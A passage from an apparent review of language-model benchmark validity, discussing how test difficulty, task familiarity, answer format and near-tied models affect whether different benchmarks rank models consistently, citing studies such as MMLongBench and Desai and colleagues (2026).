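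Making a test harder does not always improve its correlation with other tasks. *MMLongBench* (2025) similarly reports that, across 46 models that process both images and text, no needle test correlated strongly with the wider set of tasks. One visual version had especially low correlations because it was so hard that it did not separate the models. Tests that are too easy also fail to separate models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares model-written questions with human-written ones. One generated set, on which accuracy hardly varied between models, had a ρ of 0.753 with the human-written set.

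Rankings can also differ because some models are more familiar with a task than others. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but much more consistently after each model had practised the task. Liu and colleagues may have found so much agreement partly because they trained every approach on every benchmark. Researchers usually test models on a diagnostic set without training them on it, so unfamiliarity can affect the ranking.

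In the broadest recent comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked whether benchmarks for the same ability correlated, and whether they correlated more strongly than benchmarks for different abilities. For reasoning and knowledge, correlations within an ability were often no stronger than correlations between abilities. A high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that both measure reasoning, because a knowledge benchmark might correlate just as well. Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often correlated weakly, though a purpose such as measuring bias may cover several distinct things.

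A benchmark's answer format predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its stated purpose did. Benchmarks on which another language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whatever they were meant to measure. A templated test and a natural one could therefore disagree partly because only one of them is multiple-choice.

Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and they suggest that future studies do so. For a diagnostic set, this would mean checking whether models that do better on it than their general ability predicts also do better than predicted on natural examples of the same problem. Boglioni and colleagues made a similar correction when they compared diagnostic sets within single training runs.

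### Close pairs and large failures

Two rankings with a high τ can still often disagree on the order of nearly tied models, and the best two models are often nearly tied. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, reduced five benchmarks to questions that did not particularly favour any family of models. The new rankings had a τ of 0.90 to 0.95 with the old ones, so at most about 5% of all pairs changed order. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks. Removing questions at random reversed far fewer of these pairs.

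Rank agreement also doesn't measure whether scores are similar in size. When Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training data from about 88,000 examples to 1,000, the order of the 20 approaches stayed fairly similar, with a τ of 0.77, but their average accuracy fell from 78% to 43%. If every model made five times as many errors on a diagnostic set as on natural text, τ would be 1, but the diagnostic set would overstate each model's failure rate on natural text fivefold.
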